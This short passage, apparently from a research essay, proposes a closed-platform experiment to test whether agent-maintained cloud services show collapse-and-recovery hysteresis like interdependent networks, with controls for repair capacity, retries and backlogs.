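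The comparison between interdependent networks and systems of agents and cloud services is still an analogy. To show that they share a mechanism, researchers could build a closed test platform on which agents repair the services they run on. They would raise the failure rate until the platform collapsed, then lower it slowly enough for the platform to settle at each step. If the platform recovered only at a lower failure rate than the one that caused the collapse, they could repeat the test with more repair capacity that doesn't need agents. If mutual dependence caused the gap between the two rates, the gap should then close. They would also have to limit retries and clear backlogs, because retries or backlogs could produce the same gap even if the services did not depend on agents.
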